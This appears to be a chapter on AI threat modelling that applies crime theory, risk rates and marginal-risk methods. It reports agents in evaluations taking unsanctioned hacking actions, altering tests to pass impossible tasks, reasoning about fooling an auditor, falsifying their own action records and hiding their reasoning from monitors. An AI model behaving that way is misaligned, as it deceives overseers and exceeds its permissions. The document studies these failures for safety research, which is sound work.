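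| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The zero for the other five models is less reassuring than it looks. If they all had the same rate, 44 clean runs would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/44} \approx 6.6\%.$$

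The runs were not fully independent either. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts an earlier agent had left behind.

These rates don't measure how often deployed agents overstep. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most the models could do. The public can't use the models in that form. OpenAI later built its own test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. A threat model that applied AISI's 8% to everyday use could therefore overstate the rate by a factor of a hundred or more.

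AISI's findings also limit the blocked-route explanation, because they show that a blocked route may make unsanctioned actions more likely but isn't necessary for them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But some agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

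People were the capable guardians here. Besides the maintainer, a member of the public was suspicious of some of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped the evaluation within about an hour. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow because it depended on human vigilance. The flood of AI-written flaw reports has left volunteer maintainers among those with the least time to be vigilant.

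### Telling agents that an auditor is watching

Warning an agent about a guardian takes much less effort than providing one. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested whether agents cheat less when their instructions mention a human auditor. They wrote 20 small programming tasks that no agent could complete honestly. Each had a written specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The agent was told to write code that followed the specification, but also that the task counted as done only when every test passed. It could leave the faulty test failing, or cheat by altering the test or writing code to satisfy it.

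Five models worked through all the tasks under six sets of conditions, for a total of 600 episodes. In half of the episodes, the instructions included a notice that a human auditor would review every change to the files. Two Claude models never cheated. The other three cheated in 77% of episodes without the notice and 69% with it. Across all five models, the notice multiplied the odds of cheating by an estimated 0.60 (95% interval 0.35 to 1.02). This effect was not statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses ($p = 0.093$), so it remains unclear whether the notice reduces cheating on average.

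The average also hides large differences between models. Ozer and Nti later added two more models, and they ran a further 280 episodes with an extra instruction in place of the auditor notice:

| Model | Cheated without notice | Cheated with auditor notice | Cheated with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 0% |
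| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 cheated less when they had the notice. DeepSeek and Qwen did not, but their written reasoning changed. When Qwen cheated, its reasoning mentioned the possibility of being caught in 17% of episodes without the notice and 62% with it. In one episode, the reasoning included an excuse that the auditor would probably accept.

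The extra instruction told agents that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that they could leave such a test failing and report the problem. This gave them a permitted way to finish the task, which is the remedy that the blocked-route explanation implies. No model cheated in any of the 280 episodes.

It also raises the question of how much of the earlier behaviour should count as cheating, since the original instructions conflicted. Some of it clearly should, because the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of the cheating episodes, but only 30% of the final reports explained it clearly. What a model does without a clarifying sentence still matters, since an operator can't write one for every conflict in advance.

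Asking the models about their behaviour would not have revealed any of this. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, but cheated in 86% of the programming episodes. To find out whether an agent is likely to offend, a developer has to test it in situations where it has the opportunity.

In a second experiment, telling agents about an auditor increased rule-breaking. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents into 420 teams of three, gave them similar impossible tasks and told them not to discuss their work. Each team had a shared chat, and the researchers told half of the teams that a human auditor reviewed it. Of the agents given this notice, 6.3% broke the rule by posting about their task, compared with 3.2% of those without it. DeepSeek agents wrote most of the posts in both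 groups. Among the other six models, one agent posted without the notice and 16 posted with it.

Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test, and some were addressed to the team lead. Ozer and colleagues suggest that the agents treated the auditor as someone to report problems to. If so, the notice produced more rule-breaking but also more of the information a supervisor would want. Agents in the monitored teams also cheated slightly less, though the experiment was not designed to test that.

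A fourth team member, which the researchers controlled, had a clearer influence on cheating. When it announced that it had cheated, 66% of agents cheated, compared with 63% when it stayed silent and 56% when it described handling the problem honestly. DeepSeek's rate ranged from 98% with the dishonest teammate to 45% with the honest one. The two Claude models never cheated, and they told the user about the dishonest teammate in about 90% of their final reports.

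Neither experiment tested a capable guardian, because nobody was in a position to interrupt the agents. Ozer and Nti conclude that a sentence in the instructions is a weak guardian. They suggest building protection into the environment, for example with tests the agent can't see, but they haven't measured how well that would work.

### Why a very low rate can still produce many harmful acts

Human crime stays limited partly because few people want to commit it, and those who do have only so many hours in a day. An agent needs no lasting wish to do harm. It only has to take a forbidden route occasionally, and companies can run as many copies as their computers will support. The expected number of harmful acts is

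$$\text{harmful acts} = \text{runs} \times \text{rate per run}.$$

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one run in a million, and people start 100 million runs a year. The result is

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 100$$

harmful acts a year, without a single person intending any of them. A person who completed 20 tasks a day would need about 137 years to reach a million, so we would consider someone with the same rate completely trustworthy.

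Ordinary testing can't detect a rate this low. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million runs without a harmful act. The 280 episodes without cheating are compatible with a true rate of about 1.1%, which would mean about 1.1 million cases in 100 million similar runs.

Most runs are not similar, however, because researchers designed those tasks to tempt the agent. The rate per run has two parts:

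$$\text{rate per run} = \text{share of runs with an opportunity} \times \text{share of opportunities taken}.$$

If one run in 10,000 offers an opportunity for serious harm and the agent takes one opportunity in 100, the rate is one in a million runs. Experiments like Ozer and Nti's estimate only how often agents take such opportunities. How often the opportunities arise depends on what people ask agents to do and what the agents can reach while doing it, so estimating that requires records from everyday use.

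Harmful acts may also come in bursts. Copies of one model tend to respond alike, and agents that can communicate may lead each other to join in. An average of 100 harmful acts a year could come from a single incident every seven years in which 700 agents each commit one, and the six years between incidents would look safe.

### Correcting every copy at once

Agents are much easier to correct than people. A developer can record everything an agent does, find the runs that went wrong and retrain the model. Retraining changes every copy the developer hosts, whereas arresting one burglar doesn't change the others. In the illustration above, if retraining cut the rate tenfold and the number of runs stayed the same, harmful acts would fall from 100 a year to ten.

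Some evidence suggests that correction works. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training of new models. It now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation, and is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. When Anthropic recreated its incidents, newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement for a few months' work, but 30% is still very high.

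But developers can correct only what they notice. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, some agents wrote themselves notes to conceal their mistakes. The monitor covered only 20% of the training samples and took six weeks to catch this. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of its four incidents.

Records can also be unreliable. Agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts that METR examined. These were small tests, and the reasoning that METR saw was about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, because it had over a thousand extremely long transcripts.

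Training can spread a fault as widely as a correction. OpenAI found that attempts to probe beyond permitted limits became more common during one of the training runs behind the model responsible for the intrusion, and that the training then reinforced them. Punishing bad behaviour can also backfire. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which researchers penalised a model for reasoning openly about misbehaviour. The model kept misbehaving but stopped revealing its intentions, which made monitoring its reasoning less useful.

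Correcting a model centrally is therefore an advantage over policing people, but only when the developer hosts the model, monitors most of what it does and reduces the rate of harm per run faster than the number of runs grows. Developers don't have this advantage with models that people have already downloaded, because they can't make anyone replace them.

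## From what is possible to what is likely: building the threat model

Whether an AI agent is the offender or an offender's tool, a threat model has to say how often a harm is likely to happen, not only that it could. The findings on offenders, costs and guardians support an argument that some harms will become more common:

1. Some feasible harms are rare because one of the conditions for a crime is missing.
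2. Some of those conditions are missing only because offending is costly.
3. AI agents cut those costs.
4. Guardians adapt more slowly than the costs fall.

Therefore, those harms will rise. This conclusion holds only for a harm that meets all four premises, and illustrating each premise with a different crime can make the argument look stronger than it is.

### Where the argument holds

Harms can be rare even when no condition is missing. By the end of 2025, attackers had used only about one in 24 of that year's software flaws that had attack code available. There were plenty of attackers, but few needed the new flaws because older ones still worked. Calling an unneeded flaw an unsuitable target would revive Sutton's complaint, because we would be calling it unsuitable only after seeing that nobody attacked it. A missing condition still explains why many harms are rare, provided that an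 analyst names the condition beforehand.

The weakest of the four claims is that some conditions are missing only because offending takes resources such as time and skill. Scratching a parked car takes almost no time or skill, and people still seldom do it. Small-time hackers could get ready-made scripts long before chatbots arrived, so the need for technical skill was not what held them back. The best evidence for the claim comes from offenders who already turn down opportunities for lack of time, such as scam compounds that drop targets who look poor.

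AI clearly reduces the effort of reading, writing and coding, but that effort may not be what limits a crime. A thief who already has more stolen passwords than his money mules can handle gains little from a system that finds more. The reduction does matter for crimes that mostly require patient attention. It hardly matters for agents that overstep without being asked, since the burdens that limit a human criminal don't apply to them.

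Guardians, in this case the defenders, can use the same AI as attackers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that any estimate of a new risk should anticipate how defences will change in response. They judged that downloadable models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. They said this assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

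Finding flaws has proved easier than fixing them. The premise therefore seems right for volunteer maintainers, whose backlog has grown, but doubtful for the largest companies, such as Microsoft, which has kept producing fixes. A slow guardian can also succeed eventually if its improvement is permanent, as chip cards were for shops that accepted them.

Fraud that depends on long conversations probably satisfies all four premises. The offenders exist, language models can hold the conversations, and content filters have so far missed them. The argument is much weaker for mass-casualty attacks, because few people want to commit one and the physical work remains hard.

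### Asking what a system can do, and how often harm will follow

AI companies mostly base their threat models on capability. Their safety frameworks set thresholds and require extra safeguards for models that score above them in testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with mature safety-critical industries, which judge a system by the likelihood and severity of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, describes a capability as a source of risk rather than a risk in itself.

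Capability tests are popular because developers can run them before release and without secret information about criminals. But a developer who knows only that a model has crossed a capability threshold can't tell how much harm to expect or how much a safeguard would prevent. A rate-based threat model is meant to estimate both, but the figures it needs are often poor.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes three stages between the two approaches. The first, *plausibility*, is whether a system can be used for a particular harm at all. The second, *performance*, is how well, reliably and cheaply it works compared with other methods. The third, *observed use*, is whether people actually use it that way.

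A plausible misuse can still offer an offender nothing new. Goldstein and Sastry discuss a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result attracted attention from policymakers, but the exercise didn't compare the chatbot with an ordinary web search, so it couldn't show that the chatbot would help anyone more than a search would. Failed tests are also hard to interpret, because a tester who can't get a model to do something may not have found the right instructions.

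Goldstein and Sastry also cite a field experiment in which researchers sent 7,132 American state legislators letters written by either people or a language model. Legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often. The experiment shows that faking public opinion this way is possible, but it isn't evidence that anyone does it.

Observing how people use a technology can correct a threat model built around the wrong offender. In the 1980s, American analysts feared that if encryption code became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into US networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide their activities. Goldstein and Sastry therefore recommend recording the specific use, who is responsible and how often it happens. These records will always be incomplete because misuse is secret, and they become available only after a system is in use.

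The framework is about people who misuse AI. When the agent itself is the offender, data on observed use has to come from records of ordinary runs, including uneventful ones. AISI's count is the closest so far to such records, but it covers only tests.

### Harm added beyond existing tools

*Marginal risk* is the harm a system adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that the new system adds to that risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

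The method gives different results for different harms. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found little added risk in the search for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for it. They found considerable added risk in fake sexual images. People had long made these with photo-editing software, but downloadable models made it much easier to produce images of a particular person, and some of these models ran on a phone.

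The choice of baseline matters, though. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred in some way to competitors' models. Under such a policy, a company may relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safeguards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

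Small additions can accumulate. If each of ten releases adds 10% to the risk that existed just before it, every company can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the total has grown by a factor of

$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6.$$

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say whether they are comparing a model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. A fixed early baseline would prevent the gradual drift, but it is becoming harder to establish. Jackson and colleagues point out that data on attacks without AI will run out as criminals adopt it in ways nobody can see. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools and other models.

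### Putting numbers on the risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far to estimate rates. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a major state. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success, first without useful AI and then with it.

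There are no data linking a model's test scores to these four quantities, so Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists to estimate how ransomware attacks on small companies would change if AI could solve progressively harder hacking exercises. This took so much work that, for the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the specialists with a language model playing five different experts.

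In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage, though no single factor explained the increase in all seven. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the expected damage fell. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and create extra work for them. But Murray and colleagues found that the language model's ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which artificially lowered the averages. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

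The experts simulated with a language model also estimated less risk than the human experts did. The two groups' estimates of the chance of success at each step differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

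Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They left out improvements in defence because they thought attackers were likely to adopt AI faster. Their estimates for "best AI" also assume a system that could solve about half of one set of hacking exercises. AI has improved so much since then that their other scenario, in which AI solves all the exercises, is probably a better guide to the present. That scenario gave significantly higher estimates.

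### A worked example

The same four factors apply to the customer who uses one password for both a shop and her email. Suppose thieves break into email accounts like hers, look for something embarrassing and demand money to keep it quiet. Multiplying the four factors gives the yearly harm. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Before AI | After AI | Change | After AI, with a better guardian |
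|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 | 1,500 |
| Attempts per offender per year | 200 | 2,000 | × 10 | 2,000 |
| Success rate | 1% | 0.5% | × 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Loss per success | $2,000 | $1,500 | × 0.75 | $1,500 |
| Victims per year | 2,000 | 15,000 | × 7.5 | 3,000 |
| Yearly harm | $4 million | $22.5 million | × 5.6 | $4.5 million |

Attempts rise most, because a language model now reads the inboxes. The number of offenders grows by only half, in line with the evidence that AI has so far helped existing criminals more than beginners. The success rate and the average loss both fall, because thieves who can make more attempts move on to less promising and poorer people.

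To compare the factors, Murray and colleagues use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If factor $i$ changes by a ratio $r_i$, its share of all the changes is

$$\frac{\ln r_i}{\sum_j |\ln r_j|}.$$

Here attempts account for 62% and new offenders for 11%. The falling success rate accounts for −19% and the smaller losses for −8%, where a minus sign means the factor reduced the harm. Because attempts contributed most, arresting the 500 newcomers would reduce the harm much less than restoring the old limit on how many people each thief can approach.

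That result follows from the assumed tenfold rise. In Murray and colleagues' models, the number of attempts was never the largest factor, because the simulated experts expected that additional attempts would attract the police and require equipment that attackers lacked. Those limits seem more plausible for attacks on companies than for mass extortion of individuals, but data on attempts could settle the disagreement.

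In the last column, the email company improves its login checks and stops four out of five attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Before AI, the same improvement would have cut the harm from $4 million to $0.8 million. Now it brings the harm only to $4.5 million. To get all the way back to $4 million, the company would have to stop

$$1 - \frac{4}{22.5} \approx 82\%$$

of them. Displacement would make matters worse. If thieves made up a quarter of the prevented $18 million through other crimes, the total would be $9 million, more than twice the original figure.

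The company could instead close the thieves' accounts sooner, so that each thief manages only 400 attempts a year. At the same success rate, this would also bring the harm to $4.5 million. But thieves with fewer attempts would choose their targets more carefully, so the success rate would probably rise and the harm would fall by less.

Such totals are very uncertain. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about $3^{\sqrt{4}} = 9$, which puts the $22.5 million anywhere from $2.5 million to $200 million. If all four errors went the same way, the factor would be $3^4 = 81$. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current models assume independence without justification, even though an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is usually good at the others.

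Rate-based models are better for choosing between protections than for forecasting losses. A guardian that stops four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed reduces the harm fivefold, whether the harm without it would be $2.5 million or $200 million. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different estimates of expected damage and still rank the possible protections in the same order.

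### The case against relying on past rarity

Multiplying rates works badly for a harm that has never happened. If no amateur has ever attacked a certain kind of industrial plant, the baseline number of offenders is zero, and so is any multiple of it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this problem with new types of attack.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), makes the most general case against taking comfort from the past. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In reality a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of material that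 is very hard to produce. Bostrom argues that physics, not human wisdom, made bombs hard to build, and that nobody knew in advance that they would be.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a halving of the world economy for more than ten years.

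In the terms of routine activity theory, the likely offenders are already there, and only the difficulty of the act holds them back. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the past is then a poor guide. Suppose one capable person in a million would attempt such an attack in a given year, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. With 1,000 capable people, the chance of a success within ten years is about one in 10,000. If the technology becomes so easy that ten million people are capable, the world can expect ten attempts a year, and the chance of at least one success within ten years is

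$$1 - e^{-10 \times 10 \times 0.01} \approx 63\%.$$

Nobody has become more inclined to do harm, and a century without an attack would have given no warning.

Many objections concern the remedy. Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive such inventions would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Critics answer that a state with those powers could itself be a catastrophe, and Bostrom discusses such dangers too. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defends Bostrom by pointing out that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a biological technology appears with which a single malicious act could kill billions. On this reading, the case for surveillance is only as strong as the probability that such a technology will appear.

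A more basic difficulty is that no number of harmless inventions could refute the hypothesis, since the next one could always be the black ball. Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That seems fair, but it doesn't give a planner a probability.

People who want to kill on a vast scale have seldom also had skill, persistence and reliable help. This matters for intermediate cases, in which AI supplies the knowledge but someone still has to do difficult physical work. It doesn't apply to the extreme case Bostrom imagines, in which the technology is so easy to use that skill and help are no longer needed. Bostrom also allows that a vulnerability can close again if someone invents an affordable protection.

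The hypothesis is therefore not much use as a forecast, but it describes the situation in which past rarity is the weakest evidence that a harm will stay rare. In that situation, a single person could cause the harm, it would be catastrophic, and it is rapidly becoming easier to cause.

### When to plan for the worst case

A worst-case model should replace a rate-based one when a single success would be intolerable and nobody can show that its probability is low enough. A best estimate isn't enough to show this, because heavy-tailed harms can go many years without occurring. Jackson and colleagues also warn that current AI risk models may give only lower bounds, because they cover few of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can help a security team decide what to fix first, but it can't show that a system is safe.

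Some published threat models don't use numerical probabilities. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) compares its approach to NASA's planning for a space mission, in which planners look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention without arguing that any will happen. Bales is concerned with harms that make each other worse, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and growing concentrations of power. A model that estimates each harm separately and adds up the results would miss these interactions.

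Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, likewise put no figure on the chance that people lose control of advanced AI systems, though they argue that society is very likely to face that threat eventually. They advise organisations to start with where they use an agent, what it could affect from there and what permissions it has, and to give it only the permissions its task requires. If an agent that fetches documents has no way to enter a password, it matters much less whether it would misuse a password once in a thousand runs or once in a million.

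Worst-case planning is expensive, however, and it doesn't help an organisation set priorities. An organisation that plans for ordinary fraud this way will spend its budget on attacks nobody will attempt. It makes more sense to reserve worst-case limits for the few irreversible harms and plan for the rest based on how often they occur. Worst-case limits suit an agent with access to a power grid's controls, but are usually unnecessary for one that drafts marketing emails.

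### Signs that a protection is failing

Both kinds of model go out of date. Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots, with a fixed method of attack and a fixed defence. A team can partly make up for this by deciding in advance which figures would show that a protection it relies on is weakening. It also needs to check whether a change in any of those figures has an innocent explanation.

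| What has kept the harm rare | Sign that it is weakening | What else could cause the sign |
|---|---|---|
| The hours each victim takes | More fraud victims, with a smaller typical loss | Victims have started reporting small losses |
| Skill | More successful attacks that contain beginners' mistakes | Investigators are examining more attacks |
| Maintainers' time | A growing backlog, with separate teams reporting the same flaws | Finders are sending more false alarms |
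| Identity checks | Bought identities get cheaper | Criminals need fewer of them |
| Reversible payments | A growing share of losses leaves through payments that banks can't reverse | Honest customers are using those payments more too |
| Supervision of agents | Outsiders discover a growing share of unsanctioned actions before the developer does | More outsiders are looking |

Some of these signs have already appeared, including the surge in duplicates among Anthropic's flaw reports and the damaging but inept JadePuffer attack, though one attack doesn't establish a trend. Checking for the other signs would require figures that banks, platforms and AI companies mostly hold privately.

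Failed attempts are probably the most useful early warning, because they increase before the harm does. In the extortion example, the email company would see ten times as many suspicious logins per thief well before victims began to complain. If attempts rose tenfold while break-ins stayed level, the login checks would be working. But tedium would no longer be limiting the number of attempts, so a single fault in the checks would let through far more attacks than before.
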